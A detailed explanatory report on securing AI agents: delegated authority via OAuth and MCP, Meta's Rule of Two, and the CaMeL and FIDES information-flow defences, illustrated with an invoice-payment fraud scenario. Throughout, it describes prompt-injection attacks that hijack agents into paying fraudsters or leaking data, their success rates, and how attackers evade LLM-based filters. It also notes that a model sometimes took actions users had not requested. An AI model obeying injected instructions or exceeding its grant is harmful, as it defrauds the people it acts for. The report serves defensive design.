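Permissions can also accumulate. If a client lacks a scope it needs, the server's response identifies it, and the client should request a new token. The Model Context Protocol specification has the client request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it keeps access it still needs. As a result, an agent that reads customer records in the morning and sends an email through the same server in the afternoon could end up with one token that permits both. Developers who want to keep those permissions separate have to do so themselves.

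Many MCP servers fall well short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the web. Over 40% offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Testing agent frameworks with a scripted agent

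Dantuluri and Sundi asked how much protection common tools give developers even without such mistakes. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output, and consider whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. This standard is demanding but sensible, because prompt injection is so hard to rule out.

They consider four threats. The agent may become a confused deputy. A thief may copy a token and use it elsewhere. Injected text may lead an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require. And an attacker may take over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

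From these threats they derive eight requirements. They assessed three frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, as well as the MCP specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. MCP did somewhat better:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the invoice agent | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every token leads back to Clara's approval | Partial |
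| Narrowing at each hop | A sub-agent never gets more authority than the agent that called it | No |
| Key-bound tokens | A thief can't use a copied token | Partial |
| Short-lived credentials | Tokens expire soon after issue | Yes |
| Key rotation | The agent's keys change automatically | Partial |
| Revocation | Services promptly stop accepting withdrawn authority | Partial |
| Tamper-evident audit | Nobody can secretly alter the record of who authorised each action | No |
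| Checks outside the model | The model never decides whether a payment is allowed | Partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. In the LangGraph test, they replaced the language model with a script that made tool calls outside its task, and observed whether the tools ran. This separates authorisation from the model's behaviour. A well-trained model might have refused the injected instruction, which would have made the framework look safer than it was. The test shows what happens once an agent attempts such calls, but doesn't estimate how often agents do.

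By default, all three frameworks were vulnerable to all four threats. MCP was vulnerable to three and partly protected against the fourth, token theft, because a token for one server doesn't work at another. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so the result is more a warning to developers who assume authorisation is already handled than a criticism of LangGraph. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic of LangGraph and two other toolkits, which found that none of the three, by default, checked the values in a tool call against what the agent was allowed to do. Such a toolkit might control whether the invoice agent can use the payment tool, but not whether it pays €900 or €9,000.

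The ratings for MCP are less certain. The paper gives MCP full marks for short-lived tokens, though the MCP specification only recommends them. The partial mark for key-bound tokens also seems generous, because a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was meant for. A second table in the paper rates MCP differently on rotation, revocation and audit.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools and works as a reference monitor. It issues a narrower, key-bound token at each delegation and checks every tool call without consulting the model. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its own design. They then simulated a compromised sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all of them with an ordinary bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker,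 which was exactly what its task allowed. The researchers note that the ratio depends on how large they made the environment and the tasks. More importantly, the average with the broker would stay the same if another thousand tools were added.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a call to a language model, so the delay is little reason to leave it out. Setting up and running the identity system would take much more effort. The broker failed one test, as the researchers expected. An attacker who could present another agent's workload identity could also use that agent's stolen token. The reliability of key-bound tokens therefore depends on the process that issues identities.

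Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker, integrated it into the frameworks or tested it with a live model. Their claim that it blocks the confused deputy also needs qualifying, because a confused deputy, by their own definition, is authorised to do what it does. The broker can refuse an action outside the agent's grant, but if the grant allows any payment up to €1,000 and an injection changes the payee, the payment is still within the grant and the broker would not block it.

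### NIST's questions and the responses so far

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper to gather advice for a possible demonstration project, and took comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Some of the questions are general, such as what companies use agents for, how agents differ from other software, and which standards need adapting. The rest are more specific:

- How should a company identify an agent? Which details belong in its identity, should they change with each task, and should the identity depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries?
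- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should companies issue, update and revoke its keys?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action, convey what it intends to do, and act on behalf of a user? How can a company link the agent's identity to the person who approves its actions?
- How can companies apply "zero trust", the principle of verifying each request instead of trusting everything inside a network, and limit access when they can't predict what an agent will need?
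- Can permissions change while an agent works? If it combines data from several sources, who decides how sensitive the result is and whether the user may see it?
- How can companies keep tamper-proof records of an agent's actions and intentions, and connect each action to a human authorisation?
- Which controls help prevent prompt injection, and which limit the damage afterwards?

The question about combined data is especially difficult because a user might be allowed to see each of ten documents but not the conclusion an agent could draw from all ten. None of the tokens in Clara's payment would prevent the agent from revealing that conclusion.

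Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session announcement, reports over 600 formal responses. NIST's post draws on them and mostly describes old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents, such as sharing passwords and granting overly broad access. NIST also warns about agents that run on an employee's computer under her account, since they can impersonate her and use everything she can. Like Supabase, NIST expects people to tire of approving requests, and it adds that an agent may use a request for clarification to ask for a password.

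To fix these problems, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the user or system that operates it, and short-lived tokens for specific services. It thinks companies can do much of this with existing standards. Consumer services have a harder job, because they don't control their customers' agents and may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password.

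The post leaves the concept paper's harder questions largely open, including how an agent should convey its intent. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), the centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The initial project would cover agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. That would help Clara's employer more than the payments service, which receives requests from many other companies' agents.

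### A valid token for the wrong payment

Suppose the company has done all of this properly. A fraudster then poses as the supplier and emails the invoice agent that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the account number in the company's records and requests a token to pay the bill. Clara sees the supplier's name and the correct amount of €900, and approves the payment.

The payments service receives a request from the genuine agent, with a fresh token that Clara authorised. The audience, scope, expiry and key are all correct, and the payment matches the details in the token, so the service sends the money to the fraudster.

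Narrower permissions could have prevented this version of the fraud, since an agent that pays bills probably shouldn't be able to change suppliers' bank details. But the fraudster might then persuade an employee to change them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has buyers sign the details of what they authorise, and AGATE checks whether each action fits the purpose of the task. Either could catch some of these payments, depending on which details Clara or the system verifies.

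Even after the money has gone, authentication lets the company find out which agent made the payment, who approved it and which token the agent used, and revoke the agent's remaining access without locking Clara out of her account. But the token proves only that the agent had her authority to make the payment, not that she meant to pay the person who received it.

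## Meta's Rule of Two: limiting what an agent may combine in one session

The fraud against Clara's employer worked because the agent that read a stranger's email could also change the company's records and pay its bills. A company that can't reliably recognise fraudulent emails can bar any agent from having all of these abilities at once.

Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, gave a well-known version of this advice in June 2025. He warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A single tool can supply all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read private code, read public issues, which anyone can file, and publish proposed code changes. Companies have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the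 way data left their own product. Nobody can do that for tools that a user has combined, so Willison tells those users to avoid combining all three entirely.

Four months later, Meta published a design rule based partly on this warning. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
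- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context window, which contains none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

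The name comes from a 2019 guideline by Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. The guideline lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Applied directly to agents, it would arguably be stricter than Meta's rule. A language model is an unsafe way to process untrusted input, and nobody can rewrite it in a safer language, so an agent that reads strangers' emails could not have high privileges.

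### What "change state" adds

Willison's trifecta is about data theft, but an agent can do a lot of harm without sending data out, for example by deleting files. Meta's rule also covers changing state, which means altering something outside the model, such as a record, a setting or an account balance. It widens "private data" to include sensitive systems as well.

Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and can edit the company's supplier records, but can't send anything outside. It lacks one of Willison's three ingredients but has all three of Meta's properties, and an injected instruction could make it replace a supplier's account number. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's change because it covered such attacks.

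### The rule applied to two agents

Meta's main example is an email agent that summarises new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. In its attack scenario, a spam email tells the agent to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Taking away any one of the three properties breaks the attack, and the same choices exist for the invoice agent:

| What the agent gives up | Meta's email agent | The invoice agent | Cost to the company |
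|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads only emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Pays bills that employees have entered and never sees suppliers' emails | Someone has to enter every invoice |
| Sensitive access | Works without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | Asks suppliers for missing order numbers, with no access to the accounts or the bank | The agent can't check a bill or pay it |
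| Unsupervised action | Sends emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Matches invoices to orders and prepares payments for a person to approve | Payments wait until someone is available |

Emails from known suppliers can still be unsafe, because a fraudster can take over a supplier's mailbox and an honest supplier can forward text that somebody else wrote. Letting the agent read these emails might keep some automation in the first arrangement, but the company would be accepting that risk. Trusting the sender is less reasonable when an email asks for money than when it is a message between friends.

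Removing sensitive access leaves very little of an invoice agent. It couldn't even search the company's mailbox, because old emails are private data too.

The company would probably do best to give up unsupervised action, since the agent would still do the tedious reading and matching. Meta's allowance for trusted recipients suggests that the agent could still pay without approval if the money goes to a bank account already on file and the agent cannot edit that file. A fake invoice might still make the company overpay a genuine supplier, but the company could probably get that money back.

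The company would also have to look for less obvious ways the agent can act. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks the user before it books anything, and it may open only web addresses from trusted sources, because an address it composed itself could leak private details.

### Changing configuration partway through

Meta allows an agent to move between configurations within a session. An agent might start by researching a question on the web, with no access to internal systems. When the agent needs those systems, the harness grants access and disables outside communication at the same time.

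This switch has to be one-way. Text from the web stays in the model's context, so blocking further web pages would not remove an instruction that the model has already read. Private data stays there as well. The harness can take away only the ability to act, which leads to a simple check:

allow an outside action only if **not** (untrusted input has entered the session **and** the agent has used sensitive access)

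The order of the work therefore matters a lot. An agent can search the web first and then read internal records, as long as it sends nothing afterwards. Once it has read the records, it can't safely research on the web, because requesting a page also sends a message to somebody else's server. Dongol's comparison of three agents showed that even the safe order fails if the prompt already contains private data.

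Switching doesn't help the invoice agent much, because a payment uses a sensitive system and changes its state in a single tool call. Once the agent had read one supplier's email, it would be unable to pay anyone for the rest of the session.

### How often injections still succeed

These restrictions are easier to justify because models can't yet be relied on to resist injected instructions by themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, and human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried.

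The newest models do far better than that. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 results, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect injections, which reach an agent through outside content such as emails. In August, OpenAI had reported that indirect attacks on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026).

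Gray Swan's independent *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models with attacks from public competitions, shows that attack success rates vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models came close behind. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves, 94.3% of the time within the same number of attacks.

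Anthropic found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

A fraudster can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan measured this for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, so repetition helped the attackers less than it would have with independent attempts. Presumably almost every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others one soon succeeded. This is only mildly reassuring for the company, because a fraudster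 needs to find just one scenario where an attack works.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities found similar results when they retrained agents built on smaller models to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, as Zorz reports, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. Automation is making such persistent attacks easier. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder.

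Filters that discard suspicious emails have a different drawback, in that they can keep the agent from finishing its task. In one of the Waterloo tests, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the retraining did, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time because the filter discarded the data along with the injection.

Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. After reading the results from Nasr and colleagues, he described the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available. Attack success rates have fallen since then, but 2% or 3% is still too high for an agent that can empty a bank account.

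### Harm with only two properties

Willison praised the rule but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without that property can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

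This answers the objection largely by definition. If a change could cause serious harm, the system counts as sensitive and the agent has all three properties. The developer then has to recognise every sensitive system in advance, and some are easy to miss. In one test, GPT-Red manipulated an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed its prices and cancelled other customers' orders. A developer who looked only for private data might have judged that the machine had only two of the three properties.

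An agent that needs a person's approval to act can still mislead that person. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious outcomes that the rule doesn't prevent. But if the agent responds with a draft payment to a fraudster's account and Clara approves it, the company loses as much as if the agent had made the payment by itself.

Removing untrusted input doesn't prevent mistakes either, and Meta states that its rule doesn't sufficiently protect against them. An invoice agent that sees only bills entered by employees could pay one twice or misplace a decimal point. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 in rare cases took or attempted actions the user had not requested. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, and a company using the invoice agent would still need payment limits and a check for duplicates.

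### Memory between sessions

Because the limit applies to each session separately, the invoice agent could appear to comply by splitting its work. In one session, it would read suppliers' emails, compare them with the accounts and save a note about each bill. In a later one, starting with an empty context, it would read the notes and pay the bills. Neither session seems to have more than two of the properties, but if an email has led the agent to note a false account number, the agent will send the money there in the second session.

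In an annotated copy of Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentator asks whether "change state" covers the agent's internal state, guesses that it doesn't, and argues that it will need to for agents with a persistent scratch pad.

If saving a note counts as changing state, the reading session already has all three properties and needs supervision. If the notes count as untrusted input, the payment session has all three. Either way, the company can't avoid supervision by splitting the work. If neither counts, an injection can remain in the notes until the payment session reads them, much as SpAIware's instruction remained in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The same problem arises anywhere one session can write and another can read, including the accounting system.

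The company could reduce the risk by restricting what passes between the sessions. The notes could contain only an invoice number and an amount, with no free text, and ordinary software could take the account number from records that the agent can't edit. An injected instruction would not fit into those fields, but an attacker could still get a false amount through.

It could also record who wrote each piece of data. Meta suggests this for a coding agent with access to production systems, where software filters out material from untrusted authors before the model reads it. Research designs such as CaMeL and FIDES go further and permit all three properties in one session by tracking where data came from.

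### Asking a person to approve

When a task needs all three properties, Meta usually calls for human approval. This works if the reviewer can see what the agent is about to do and knows a fact that the agent may have got wrong. Clara could catch an inflated bill because she knows what the company ordered, but she missed the false account number in the earlier fraud because she had no reason to question it.

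Clara is also likely to approve by habit. Suppose the company pays 200 bills a week and receives one fraudulent bill a year. If she has to approve every payment, she will see 10,400 requests a year. She could approve them all unread and be wrong only once, so nothing in her daily work would warn her that she had stopped checking. Supabase and NIST expect people to tire of such requests. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

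Consumer products put this burden on people who are even less prepared. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, it described a "watch mode" that would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and on both the agent kept going after he switched to another application. He considers it unfair to leave security decisions to users. VentureBeat reports that he made the same complaint about Anthropic's Cowork, objecting to the idea that non-programmers should watch for signs of prompt injection.

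Some agents also run when nobody is available to approve their actions. Meta concedes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background processes, and it is researching whether "oversight agents" could give approval instead. An oversight agent would not become inattentive through boredom, but if it has to read the supplier's email to judge the payment, the email can contain an injection aimed at it as well. Nasr and colleagues easily got past filters built on language models, so such a reviewer doesn't yet seem to be a reliable means of validation.

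It makes more sense to ask people to confirm rarely, and to show them the fact their decision depends on. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url feature does this when data is about to leave a conversation, by showing the user exactly what information an agent would transmit and blocking the transfer unless the user confirms.

The company could let the invoice agent pay ordinary bills to accounts already on file without approval, within a daily limit, and require approval for a new supplier, a changed bank account or an unusually large amount. If that came to five requests a week, Clara would get 260 a year instead of 10,400, and they would include the fraud she most needs to catch.

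The harness should write the request from the actual payment details, because a compromised model could generate a misleading description. For a changed account, it could show Clara the old and new numbers side by side, along with a phone number from the original contract. She could then call the supplier before approving the payment.

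## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking where data came from before letting it leave

Under the Rule of Two, the invoice agent can't pay anyone without supervision once it has read a supplier's email, even if every detail of a payment comes from the company's own records. A system that tracked the source of each piece of data could let that payment through and stop one that used an account number from the email. CaMeL (Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich) and FIDES (Microsoft), two research systems from 2025, work this way.

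### Labels for secrecy and trust

Both systems use information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Software labels each piece of data when the agent obtains it, copies the labels to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with it. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data.

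If an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and only she and Alex may read it. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures, and only he and Alex may read it. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could reply to him.

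Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls:

- Take a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the details of the action are trusted.
- Send data only if recipients ⊆ readers(data).

The first rule would stop a supplier's email from causing a payment, and the second would stop the agent from sending that supplier the payroll. By itself, the second rule limits what an attacker can learn but doesn't prevent prompt injection, because an injected instruction could still make the agent delete something or send data that the recipient is allowed to see.

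The labels are hard to use with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once an email is in the prompt, every later tool call counts as untrusted and the company is again limited by the Rule of Two. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping the email away from the model that plans the work.

### One model plans and another reads

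The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools without reading their contents.

An injection in an email then cannot add a tool call, but it can still change the details of one, as the CaMeL team pointed out. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts their example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there. Dongol models a related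 leak, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that was already part of the plan.

CaMeL adds labels to the two-model design so that software can catch such substitutions.

### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

Suppose Clara asks the agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from a particular supplier. The privileged model sees her request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It might look like this:

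```
email = get_latest_email(sender=supplier)
bill = query_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The model has to write all of this before anyone opens the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

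| Line of the program | What happens | What the interpreter knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail tool returns the supplier's email | The text came from outside the company |
| 2 | The quarantined model finds an amount of €900 and an account number | Both values depend on the email |
| 3 | The interpreter checks the payment policy before it calls the bank | The account number and the amount are both untrusted |

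Suppose a fraudster has got into the supplier's mailbox and sent an invoice with a different account number. The first two lines run normally, and the quarantined model returns the fraudster's number. It may have followed a hidden instruction, or it may have read the invoice correctly. The program's steps are the same as they would have been for a genuine invoice, so the two-model design does not detect the fraud.

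Only the check on the third line can catch the substitution, and only if the company has written a suitable policy. With no policy for payments, the interpreter would pay the fraudster. A policy that required every argument to be trusted would stop the fraud but also block every genuine invoice, because the amount always comes from the email. The company needs something more specific:

allow the payment if the account matches the supplier's record **and** the amount is within the limit; otherwise ask Clara

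The fraudster's number doesn't match, so the interpreter holds the payment. The interpreter has recorded that the number came from an email, so it could also include this in its prompt to Clara.

### How FIDES differs

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call, gets the result and then chooses the next. When a result is less trusted than what the model has already seen, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can also hide only part of a result. In a list of bank transactions, for instance, the model might see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines that outsiders wrote.

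For Clara's request, the model would fetch the email, ask a quarantined model to extract the details, and pass the resulting variables to the payment tool. The decision to pay is trusted because it follows from her request, but the account number is not, because it comes from the email. A policy that checks only the decision would let the fraud through, so the company would also need to require a trusted account number. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar rule for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be.

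The main difference from CaMeL is that the planning model in FIDES can open a variable. This makes its context untrusted, so policies may block its later actions. CaMeL's planning model never receives the results. Its program can include branches, such as "if the amount is over €1,000, ask Clara", but the model has to write them in advance.

FIDES also has a compromise for when the planning model needs only one fact. Suppose Alex asks the agent to schedule a meeting if any of his emails request one. A quarantined model can answer yes or no, and a policy can let the planning model act on that answer. An attacker controls at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A wrong answer could still do damage if the question were whether a manager had approved an invoice.

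### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers have tested both systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which measures whether agents can do useful work under attack. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The original version pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. One of the attacker's goals in that environment is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

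Ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the agent completed its task and whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too. They measure how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o and found that its protection came at a high price. This is how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

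| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Over all 97 tasks, the completion rate fell from about 82% for the unprotected agent to about 52% for FIDES. Some of the loss was due to the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, hiding data in variables reduced completion by only 6.3% when policies were off, and with policies on, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent.

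Under attack, the ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 without policies, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and obeying the instructions inside, and none with policies. The benchmark had counted three successful attacks with policies, but the researchers dismissed them after inspecting them. One reason for dismissing a case was that a policy permitted the injected action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. So "none" means that no attack broke the policies, though an attack could still have had some effect. The policies also did not check tool arguments, so they would not have caught a fraudster's account number, as Clara's employer needs.

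*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of CaMeL's released code by an outside team. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack and 195 of the 629 with one. The team was comparing CaMeL with its own system, which completed 59 of the 97, and had to adapt the CaMeL code to the test setup, so these numbers may slightly understate CaMeL's performance. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

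CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues say FIDES also adds delay and tokens through its extra model calls, and that they had not tried to make it efficient.

Newer models are better at planning without seeing tool outputs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a separate benchmark of multi-agent industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

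Zero successful attacks on a benchmark is weaker evidence for a defence than it sounds. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attacks from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo against GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and all of them failed, which they warn may only show that the benchmark's attacks are weak. A poor defence can also stop every attack. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that removes tools the agent doesn't seem to need did so in the banking tests, but the agent completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 86.6% when undefended. The better reason to trust CaMeL or FIDES is that their checks don't depend on how an attacker words an instruction.

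### Fewer requests for approval

Some of the FIDES team have replied to the criticism that their approach sacrifices too much. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it assumes that both the protected and unprotected agents work alone, although nobody would allow the unprotected one to do so. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most consequential actions.

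With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES, which asked only when an action failed a policy check, needed 18.8 and completed a similar number of tasks. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%.

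This is a good argument for a company that already makes Clara approve everything. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that the reviewer rejects every action caused by an attack, and Clara might not. They leave the design of better approval requests to later work.

### Writing the policies

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not solved, and it lists the work of writing and maintaining security policies as an important limitation. Willison called CaMeL the first prompt injection defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He finds them hard himself after two decades in the field.

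FIDES became an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026, and GitHub's command-line agent also has experimental support for it. To add another MCP server through Microsoft's labelling gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and choose or write a policy for the server.

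Developers can easily overlook a label or field name that these defences depend on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft is asking users whether to reverse that default. Reversing it would be safer for an agent with access to a bank account. *The Same Zero* describes a smaller slip in a different defence, which looked for a message's destination in fields with names like "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool calls them "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

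### When the next step depends on the email

Clara's request works well in CaMeL because she has said what to do and the email only has to supply the details. If she asked the agent to deal with whatever the supplier wanted, the privileged model couldn't write a useful program without knowing what that was. It could plan for an invoice, a query and a complaint, but not for everything a supplier might ask.

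Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on data the agent finds while working. It does in only 5% of the workspace tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, many of which involve reading a file and doing what it says. FIDES often failed these data-dependent tasks. The researchers say it mostly failed as intended, because its policies forbid following instructions from a file that an outsider could have changed. Real work may contain more tasks like these. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties.

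CaMeL also needs the exact format of each tool's results in advance, because its planning model writes the code to handle them before it receives any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those formats to the tool descriptions in both of their benchmarks. They regard this as a modest, one-time job.

In FIDES, a single unnecessary step can block the rest of a task. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the model fetched the list of channels anyway, which made its context untrusted. Microsoft acknowledges that an untrusted message can restrict everything an agent does afterwards, and is considering labels that apply to individual messages or fade as the harness condenses old text. Other researchers try to work out which messages influenced an answer. This would let agents take more actions, but Costa and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such guesses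 because they could weaken the guarantee.

Prudentia lets the user endorse a piece of untrusted data by reading it and declaring it trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but then has to notice if one of the tasks is not what it seems.

### Leaks through what the agent does

An agent can reveal a secret without including it in a message. If it emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above €100,000, the supplier learns something about the balance whatever the email says. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call but does not prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any action an outsider could observe once the agent has read a secret. They chose a weaker guarantee that agents can work with, as the designers of web browsers and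 a well-known Android privacy tool had done.

CaMeL goes further and blocks the email in this example, because the decision to send it depends on the balance. Garby and colleagues found that it can still miss less direct leaks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged because of a secret, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. They also found that CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover its retry mechanism. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could in principle reveal the secret bit by bit.

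These gaps probably matter less to Clara's employer than a badly written payment policy. CaMeL's planning model writes its program without reading any emails, so an outsider can't directly ask it for a program that leaks. Still, the gaps show that CaMeL lacks a proof covering every program it might run, and its developers have called formal work on this a "crucial direction". Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved that its labels account for such flows, except for information leaked by whether a program finishes. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

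### Passing data between agents

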